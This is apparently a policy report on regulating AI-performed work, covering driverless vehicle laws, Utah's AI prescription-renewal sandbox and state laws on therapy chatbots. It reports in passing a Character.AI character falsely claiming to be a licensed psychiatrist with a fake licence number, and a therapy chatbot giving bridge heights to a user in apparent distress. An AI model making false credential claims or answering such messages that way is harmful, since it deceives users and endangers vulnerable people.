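Jones and the whitening salons were also easy to find because they had to advertise for customers. Neither board had to find out what was happening inside a firm. A licensed dentist or surveyor who automated most of an office would have given the boards no reason to send a letter.

### Changing what a licence certifies

Lovén suggests three ways to adapt licences to work that AI does. Each draws on existing practice or legal rules, but none has been tested in medicine, law or engineering.

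A narrower credential could certify someone to use a particular AI-assisted workflow, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. This would connect the licence to the tool, but it would create a lot of work for regulators because AI products change far more often than aircraft do, and a board would have to decide which updates require a new approval.

Another option is to make licence holders strictly liable for AI output that they sign, so an injured customer wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The board wouldn't need to inspect anything, and licence holders would have a reason to check the software's work properly. But customers would still have to notice the error, and a small practice might need insurance to cover a large claim. Insurers could then limit which tools practices use by refusing to cover those they considered unreliable.

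Lovén's remaining proposal is to audit the workflow. Auditors would see how a practice uses AI and whether anyone reviews the results, which they couldn't tell from a signature. This would extend regulation into the office but cost more than checking a licence. The auditors, like other gatekeepers, would also depend on their clients for fees.

Governments could also weaken the licence. If a US state replaced it with certification, companies could sell AI-made maps openly, and customers who wanted a qualified surveyor could still look for the title. This would suit work whose quality customers can judge, but it would protect neighbours less when an inaccurate map leads someone to build on their land. Certification might not last either, since Carollo and colleagues found that more than half of certification and registration rules were eventually replaced by licensing.

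## Driverless vehicles

Driving also requires a licence, but some legislatures have changed the law to allow driverless cars. Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator of the car. New York still requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Waymo can therefore carry passengers without a driver in Austin but not in Buffalo, although the software is the same.

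### Who controls what

The federal government regulates the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, so a new model needs no federal approval before it goes on sale. Waymo installs its system in vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals, which can meet the ordinary standards. Zoox's vehicle has neither, so Zoox needed an exemption.

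No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, though companies usually recall their cars before being ordered to. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi recall is often a software update, so it may take few cars off the road.

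US states regulate drivers through licences, registration, insurance and traffic law. These rules work poorly for driverless cars. Until July 2026, for example, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. They can now send the company a notice of noncompliance.

US cities traditionally regulate taxis, but only as far as their state lets them. California treats robotaxi companies as charter carriers, like limousine firms, so the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates them instead of city taxi regulators. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars. New York City has more power because its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses vehicles that carry passengers for hire.

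### Permission in California and in Texas

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs permission for each of these steps:

1. The DMV permits it to test its cars with a safety driver.
2. The DMV permits it to test them with nobody in the driver's seat. The company must have a remote link to the car and a plan for police and firefighters who have to deal with it.
3. The DMV permits deployment, which opens the cars to the public in the areas and conditions that the permit lists.
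4. The Commission issues a charter-party permit.
5. The Commission authorises the passenger service. It has separate permits for rides with and without a safety driver, and for pilots and paid service. For paid driverless rides, the company must submit a plan for keeping passengers safe.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. That October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. The DMV could stop the service with one decision, without a court first finding Cruise liable. Cruise never resumed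 its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the suspension may not have been the only reason.

Texas had no such permit to suspend. Its 2017 law let a company put a driverless car on the road without applying to anyone, as long as the car was registered and insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law.

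Since Senate Bill 2807 took effect in late May 2026, driverless vehicle operators in Texas have needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it. Texans can also file complaints about the cars on the department's website, according to ABC13 Houston. The authorisation process relies mostly on self-certification. Companies state that their cars meet the legal requirements and supply a plan for emergency workers.

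The new law hasn't visibly delayed Waymo. The company opened its San Antonio service to anyone with its app on October 14, 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Texas now has the power that California used against Cruise, but it doesn't make companies wait the way California does. If the Texas department never uses that power, the law will have changed little except the paperwork.

### Four places that held back in 2026

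**New York.** In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in her budget to legalise commercial robotaxi pilots everywhere in the state except New York City. Popa reports that she withdrew the proposal a month later after an outcry, so the old law stayed in place without a vote by legislators. Opposition was strongest in New York City, even though the plan excluded it. Opponents may have expected the pilots to be a first step towards the city.

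Spending on lobbying doesn't seem to have helped Waymo. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, the ninth-largest amount of any client. Uber and a group it backs reported nearly all the rest, $12.7 million, which went mainly towards changing car insurance law. Uber got two of the three insurance changes the governor proposed.

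Jefferson links the difference in spending to the difference in results. This could be right, but Hochul dropped the robotaxi plan early in the session, which left Waymo with less to lobby for. The two companies also faced different opponents.

In Massachusetts, the governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through a clause in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It dropped the clause in the spring after the App Drivers Union and other labour groups met the economic development secretary, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on Boston Globe reporting. The union represents more than 70,000 drivers. The secretary said only that hearing from labour, employers and communities was essential, so the evidence that the union caused the change is the Globe's account and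 the timing. The governor could also drop the clause easily, because the rest of the bill didn't depend on it.

An Illinois bill by Representative Kam Buckner would allow a limited pilot in counties with more than a million residents, Sangamon County, and three counties near St. Louis (Miller 2026, *Buckner on Giannoulias' self-driving car concerns*). In mid-November the bill was still in the House Rules Committee (Shepherd 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). On November 24 Waymo was still paying for advertisements asking the state to let it in.

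The Service Employees International Union, which opposes the bill, estimates that each driverless car replaces four drivers because it can operate around the clock. A week has 168 hours, or about four 40-hour workweeks. But the estimate assumes that the car has passengers overnight and never stops for charging or cleaning, so four full-time jobs is probably too high. The number of people affected could still be four or more, since many rideshare drivers work part-time.

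A union spokesperson also suggested letting one driverless car onto the road for each driver who leaves Uber or Lyft. Robotaxis would then spread only as fast as drivers quit, and nobody would directly lose a job to a machine. This would be a much tighter limit than a safety permit, because better software wouldn't loosen it.

Minnesota's legislature failed to agree on a law for driverless vehicles in the spring, which left the matter to cities. On October 1 the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. Monitors would have needed a driver's licence and earned at least the minimum wage, and the rule would have taken effect in October 2027, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Supporters said they wanted to protect drivers' jobs.

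Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, which his spokesperson had called "a back door ban". That description seems fair. In June Waymo sold more than 500,000 rides a week, and it had recalled about 3,500 vehicles that spring, so each car was giving roughly 20 rides a day. At a minimum wage of about $16 an hour, a monitor who rode along for 16 hours a day would cost $256, or about $13 a ride, which would probably remove most of what Waymo saves by not having a driver.

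On October 15 seven council members voted to override the veto, MPR News reports, two fewer than they needed. Even with nine votes, the ordinance might not have survived, because it was unclear whether Minnesota cities have the authority to regulate driverless cars. Frey's office also feared that a strict city rule would provoke the legislature into barring cities from regulating them.

Driverless services need a change in the law in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, so their opponents there only had to block that change. In Minneapolis, opponents had to pass a rule, and they failed even though a majority of the council supported them.

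### What delay cost and what it saved

The harm from keeping robotaxis out depends mostly on whether they crash less than human drivers. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, and covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

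Waymo's own comparison is larger and more favourable. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counts 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

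The method is to count Waymo's crashes and divide by its miles, then do the same for human drivers in comparable places. Waymo estimates the human rate from police records and mileage data, and adjusts it for crashes that nobody reported. There are several objections:

- The two kinds of crash data don't match. Driverless companies have to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often exchange details and leave. An analyst has to decide which of Waymo's crashes would have shown up in human records. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the IIHS study because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through.
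- The average may hide differences between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the IIHS result.
- Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Comparing them with human drivers on the same streets removes part of this advantage, but it may not fully account for weather or time of day.
- The mileage is too small to settle the question of deaths. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only three or so deaths over 271 million miles.
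- The results apply to Waymo. They give no information about Tesla, Zoox or any driverless truck.

The first objection could also work in Waymo's favor. If many minor human crashes are missing from the records, the true human rate is higher and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. None of these objections seems large enough to eliminate a 68% gap, and a study by insurers' researchers is harder to dismiss than a company's own count. Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than human drivers on the streets they serve.

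For a rough estimate of the harm from delay, suppose a city keeps out 1,000 robotaxis that would each drive 50,000 miles a year. At Waymo's rates, those 50 million miles would involve about 155 fewer injury crashes than if people drove them. If the true reduction is 68%, the number falls to about 130. Both estimates assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. Some riders would otherwise have taken the subway, and robotaxis drive empty between customers, so the true figure is lower.

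Delay also had benefits. Cities without robotaxis avoided incidents like those in Houston, where a car nearly went the wrong way in a car-pool lane in March, and California, where three cars drove into a freeway construction zone in November. If these cities admit Waymo later, they will get software that already accounts for those mistakes, although nobody would have found the faults if every city had waited. Drivers also kept their incomes in the meantime, partly because passengers put up with higher fares or longer waits. That counts as a benefit mainly to people who care more about drivers' losses than passengers'.

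### Driverless trucks

Under Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration rules, a truck driver working between US states needs a commercial licence and regular medical examinations, and may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off. In 2018 the Department of Transportation said it would no longer assume that the driver of a commercial vehicle is human. On this reading, a truck without a person doesn't break the rules on drivers.

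The limit on drivers' hours makes automation more valuable. At 55 miles an hour, a human driver covers about 600 miles a day, while a driverless truck that stopped for only two hours would cover about 1,200.

Some rules still assume that a truck has a human driver. One requires the driver of a broken-down truck to put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, and it came closer to requiring a human in the truck than the licensing rules did. Aurora, a driverless truck company, and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. The agency granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

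Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks. No government had required this. PACCAR acted as a gatekeeper that Aurora could not replace as easily as a customer.

In California, labour has opposed self-driving trucks through the legislature, the executive and the courts. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Department of Motor Vehicles, whose older rules kept self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds off public roads, proposed in 2025 to admit them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Teamsters California, a truck drivers' union, sued the department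 over its new regulations. A court could delay the trucks by suspending the regulations during the case, even if the union eventually loses.

Refusing to allow driverless vehicles probably slows trucks more than taxis. A taxi company barred from Boston can serve Denver just as well, whereas a trucking company barred from California can't run driverless trucks all the way from Texas to the port of Los Angeles. It could hand the load to a human driver at the border, but that adds a stop and a driver. One large US state can therefore reduce the value of driverless trucks in neighbouring states.

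### Federal preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state or local law by national law, would make many of these disputes irrelevant. Federal law already does this to a limited extent. Once NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, US states can't enforce a different one, so California can't set its own airbag standard, for example. But NHTSA has no standard for how software drives, so this rule has displaced little state law on driverless vehicles so far.

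States may lose some of their power over driverless cars without an act of Congress. On September 3, 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a plan that includes the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles. If NHTSA adopts one, companies could argue that it replaces a state DMV's judgement of whether a car drives safely. States would answer that they are licensing a driver, which has always been their job. Courts would then have to separate rules for the vehicle from rules for the driver, though in a driverless car the two are the same thing. Writing a standard usually takes years.

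Congress has considered bills to limit state regulation of driverless vehicles. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped US states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars and raised the cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 100,000 a year per manufacturer. The Senate never passed it. A 2025 House bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, would override state rules that require a person on board self-driving trucks.

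The bill most likely to carry such provisions is the $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act, a road-funding package, because Congress has to renew road funding regularly. The House transportation committee approved it in May 2026, with one member of each party voting against it. Safety groups complained that it would weaken truck safety standards and lead to a rapid rollout of untested driverless vehicles, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

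The bill had not become law by mid-November, and the Democrats won the House in that month's elections. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, co-sponsored the bill and has said he won't start from scratch. The change of majority therefore doesn't end its chances, though unions may have more influence over the next version. As of December 2026, US states still decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads.

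### Whether refusal slowed the technology

Robotaxis meet all five conditions for enforcement in New York, as they do in California. Waymo hasn't tried to carry passengers in New York illegally, so the authorities haven't had to punish it. Minneapolis had all of these conditions except a permission requirement and clear legal authority, and Waymo's cars are still on its streets, with people behind the wheel.

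The conditions don't cover legislative inaction, which kept robotaxis out of New York and let them into Texas. An enforceable rule is much easier to keep than to create, but this helps opponents only where an old law happens to exclude the technology. Traffic law often does because legislators assumed a human would be driving, while few laws assume that a human will process claims.

Waymo kept growing nationally through all of these refusals. It served ten US cities in June 2026 and 14 by September 2, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By late November it served 15 cities, according to the company's advertisement in Capitol Fax's *It's time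 to bring safer rides to Illinois* (2026). It is also preparing services in London, Tokyo and Germany.

This growth doesn't prove that the refusals sent cars elsewhere. They would have if Waymo is short of cars, but if it is short of good markets, losing the country's largest ride-hailing market makes its whole fleet smaller. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, so money probably isn't what limits it, but it hasn't said how many more cars it would run if New York let it in.

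The refusals may not even have delayed service in the places that made them. In November, Waymo's drivers were still mapping streets in Chicago, and the company was preparing its newest vehicle for winter weather. It had announced no launch date for Chicago or Minneapolis. Even if a law allowing driverless service had passed in the spring, paid rides might not have started in either city by December.

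Delay is hard to measure even where a regulator clearly caused a wait. In San Diego, Waymo waited almost nine months for the Commission after the DMV had approved the expansion. Yet it opened there to riders in the same week as in Tampa, and Florida hasn't required a permit for driverless cars since 2019. Either Waymo wasn't ready in San Diego much earlier, or it would have opened there months before Tampa if California had let it.

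The clearest national slowdown of 2026 came from California, which had already let Waymo in. After the state's freeway ban in November, the company suspended its freeway rides in other US states too. It might have done so anyway, since the same software drives all of its cars. New York could not have had that effect on the rest of the country because it had no service to suspend.

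## Medicine and mental health care

Makers of medical software have even more room to choose which rules apply to them than Tesla, which avoids California's robotaxi rules by carrying passengers under a limousine-type permit. The main federal test is what a company intends its product for. A language model that tidies up a doctor's notes needs no medical approval, but if a company sold the same model to diagnose skin cancer, it would be a medical device and the company would generally need permission first.

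### Four gates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and new kinds of device get a fuller review. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

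In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the medical device rules, including billing software and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. It also exempted software that advises clinicians, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. This exemption can cover a tool that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, but not one that suggests it to a patient.

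US states license clinicians, so even software that the FDA allows to be sold can treat patients only as a tool of somebody who holds a licence. Federal law also requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for any prescription drug. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe if the FDA had authorised the software and the state agreed.

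Insurers are the remaining check on adoption. A clinic can lawfully use a product that no insurer covers, but it has to absorb the cost or charge the patient.

| Gate | Who controls it | AI that has to pass | AI that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device review | FDA | Software that reads X-rays or diagnoses patients | Billing and note-taking software, wellness apps, much advice software for clinicians |
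| Licensing | US states | Software that offers treatment in its own right | Tools that a licensed clinician uses |
| Prescribing | Federal and state law | Software that authorises a drug | Software that drafts an order for a clinician to sign |
| Payment | Medicare and other insurers | Products that depend on insurance money | Products that patients or hospitals pay for themselves |

LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, has met the requirements that apply to it. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It gives a result without a specialist reading the image, and refers patients with a positive result to an eye doctor. Clinics have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021. Prescribing law doesn't affect it because it doesn't prescribe treatment.

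### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, wanted to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

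Utah could do this because its legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, which offers temporary, supervised exemptions from existing rules. The agency that normally enforces a rule must also sign any exemption from it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed in October 2025 and announced the agreement on January 6, 2026.

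The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
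3. The software asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement listed 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. None is a controlled substance, the legal category for drugs with a risk of abuse, and the company left out injectables. But the list isn't trivial. It includes vitamin E, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

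Human review was supposed to shrink in three phases. Physicians would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after it reached the pharmacy for the next 1,000. They would then check 5–10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% would carry the name of a physician who had not reviewed them.

The named prescriber is also less accountable than usual. The division promised not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises renewals, and gave similar protection to a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's later assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Under the agreement as signed, the prescriber's main legal risk is a malpractice suit, because patients kept their right to sue. Companies in the programme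 must also carry insurance that covers AI errors or insure themselves, so insurers may take on some of the oversight that the licensing division gave up.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

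The division and the AI office refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), they argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because physicians were still approving every renewal, and that practising physicians had reviewed the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

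The medical board, like San Diego's transit agency in its protest against Waymo, had no power to stop the deployment. But the office set up a joint working group with the board and now takes proposals to that group before approving them. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board urging it to push for strong safeguards.

Part of the dispute is about what to compare the software with. The board described a renewal as it ought to happen, while Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, notes in Stanford HAI's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewing by email is unpaid work for prescribers who already have too much administration. Software that asks eight sets of questions could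 be an improvement on a tired doctor who approves most requests after a glance, but probably not on a doctor who knows the patient well.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Press reports put physicians' rate of agreement with the software at 91% or 97%. Both figures come from the same data but measure different things.

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and approved most of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of cases.

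The remaining 28% of cases went to a physician because the software declined to renew. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician thought this was right in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%. Out of 1,000 requests, these rates imply:

- 720 recommended renewals, of which the first physician questioned about 65 and neither physician supported about 22
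- 280 cases passed to a physician, of which about 87 didn't need to be

The 91% figure is the better measure because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second reader of the other 91% might have rejected some of them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

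Even so, 91% might be about as good as a doctor would do. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there had been no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients. The results are reassuring about phase one, when a physician could catch each mistake, but are much weaker evidence of how the software would do without a physician.

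### From renewals to first prescriptions

The office then slowed the pilot. Phase two was originally going to begin after the first 250 patients, but the office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, the total rises from 250 to 2,250. The office also removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the office decides whether to extend it.

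Utah meanwhile expanded the sandbox, approving Legion Health to renew psychiatric drugs, August AI to renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness to provide physical therapy exercises. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its AI could write first prescriptions for acne. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). When officials announced the Doctronic pilot nine months earlier, they had stressed that the pilot's AI would never start a new treatment.

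Mello warned about this kind of "scope creep" soon after the first pilot began. But Utah also became stricter in some ways. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two pilots. Nolla needs 95% and no serious adverse events. Doctronic's original agreement lists benchmarks without such numbers, and its 91% would fail both of the newer tests. The 98% threshold may be higher than the rate at which two physicians would agree with each other, in which case a company could pass only if its reviewers were lenient. Since the company employs the reviewers, it would have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

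In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the sandbox flawed and argues that AI doing a clinician's work needs a common licensing standard, as doctors have. A shared standard would stop companies from negotiating their own terms, but it would take far longer to agree on than a 12-month contract. Utah argues that the contract produces the evidence on which to base a standard.

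A regulatory sandbox can speed up a deployment only if a rule was blocking it. Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before it could send prescription renewals to pharmacies, because pharmacists won't dispense a prescription drug without a valid prescription. The pharmacy counter is therefore as good a place to enforce rules as a court's filing desk, but a conversation with an AI about depression doesn't pass through any similar checkpoint.

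### Four laws on AI therapy

Mental health chatbots were the first target of Utah's AI office in 2024. Its director, Zach Boyd, called them "really unreliable" at the time, according to Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024). Laws passed by four US states took effect in 2025 and differ a lot in what they cover.

| | What the law does | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer |
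|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (May 2025) | Allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data | $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Nevada (July 2025) | Bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care, or claiming that their AI can provide it | $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
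| Illinois (August 2025) | Bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| New York (November 2025) | Requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they aren't talking to a person | $15,000 per day | Attorney General |

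Illinois also restricts how licensed therapists may use AI. They can use it to schedule appointments or, with the client's consent, to write notes. They can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it produces. Breaches in a private session would be hard to detect.

Only New York decides which software to regulate mainly by what the software does. Its law covers systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. A company can't avoid that definition by renaming its product, but it can argue that it didn't design its general assistant to simulate a relationship.

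There is very little public record of enforcement, and Illinois and Nevada apparently announced no fines under their laws in 2025. But some companies responded to the laws without being fined. Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped serving users in Illinois and told them that the law had banned apps like it but not less regulated chatbots.

Other companies changed their wording. Earkick, a mental health app with a chatbot, at first avoided the word "therapist", according to a September 2025 Associated Press article on therapy apps. It adopted the term after users put it in their reviews, because the word helped people find the app in searches. Around the time of the new laws, Earkick dropped the term again and changed its website's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", though users would have had much the same conversation under either name.

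Such changes can still have some effect. Someone who wants treatment for severe depression may be less likely to rely on a self-care app than on one that calls itself a counsellor, and Earkick presumably lost some users when it became harder to find in searches. But a ban on AI therapy that firms can comply with by editing a website works more like certification than licensing.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

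Pennsylvania is testing whether an old licensing law can be applied to a chatbot without a new statute. Character.AI lets users create fictional characters and chat with them. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, sued the company for the unlawful practice of medicine. It alleges that a character told an investigator it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so.

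Pennsylvania asked the court to order the company to stop. To win, it must persuade the court that software can practise medicine, or that the company practises medicine when its software talks like a doctor. The company could also argue that users wrote the characters, or that the conversations are protected speech. In a separate Florida case in 2025, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The Supreme Court's later decision on counsellors' speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* may help the company more.

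The false licence makes this an easier case than most. If Pennsylvania won on that ground alone, Character.AI would have to stop its characters from claiming credentials, which it could probably do with a filter. They could still discuss a user's depression. A ruling that the advice itself was medical practice would matter far more, since it would apply to every general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

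### Health questions to general chatbots

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. A poll published in March 2026 by the health research organisation KFF found that about a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for a November 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open and found that 13%, equivalent to about 5.4 million people nationwide, had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous.

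By comparison, Utah's first phase was meant to cover 250 patients, with a physician checking each decision. It is partly reasonable to scrutinize prescription renewals more than chatbot answers, because a renewal gives someone a drug. But nobody has to approve a chatbot's answer about chest pain, and a wrong one can be more dangerous than an unnecessary month of allergy tablets.

OpenAI says its health features support medical care and are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep ChatGPT outside the medical device rules. The disclaimer isn't a complete defence, because the FDA can also consider how a company designs and promotes a product. But it would be hard to show that a company intends a product to treat depression when people also use it to write code and plan holidays.

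A rule based on claims falls mostly on specialised products. A therapy app has to say that it helps with anxiety or depression to attract users, and regulators can use that claim as evidence. Therapy apps that remove the claim lose some customers, but general chatbots lose none because they attract the same users without mentioning mental health.

A rule based on function would cover both, but somebody would have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. Companies would then have to monitor private conversations for it, and might stop their chatbots from discussing distress at all to avoid breaking the rule. New York's law avoids some of these problems by requiring a response to signs of suicide without regulating the rest of the conversation. The duty is narrow enough for an official to test by typing in a few messages, which no regulator could do with a general ban on AI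 therapy.

### The argument over the bans

The case for banning AI therapy starts from its failures. In 2025, Moore and colleagues at Stanford and other universities tested chatbots with messages that a therapist would find alarming. One message mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and a therapy chatbot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. A licensing board could discipline a human therapist for that answer, but not a chatbot, and users in distress are badly placed to judge the quality of the help they get. The bans also stop companies from using the word "therapy" to win trust that licensed professionals earned.

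However, many people would have no therapist if they lost access to the chatbot. Utah estimates that up to 500,000 of its residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. Some evidence on specialised chatbots is also favourable. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for treatment, in a randomised trial of 210 adults published in 2025. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, more than in the comparison group.

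The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, but a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who can't get one. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which most commercial apps don't do. The trial is therefore evidence for supervised chatbots like Therabot and provides little evidence about the apps that Illinois drove out.

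Specialised products were already struggling before the bans. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when one of its advisory committees discussed them that November.

The bans probably do some good where a company was selling an untested chatbot as a therapist. Their main weakness is that people can switch to a general chatbot. An Illinois resident who can't open the therapy app Ash can open ChatGPT, which the law barely restricts and which nobody has approved for therapy either. The ban protects that person only if the general chatbot is safer than the app, or if losing the app leads them to a human therapist. People are least likely to switch to a human therapist in places with few therapists, where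 the case for allowing the app was strongest.

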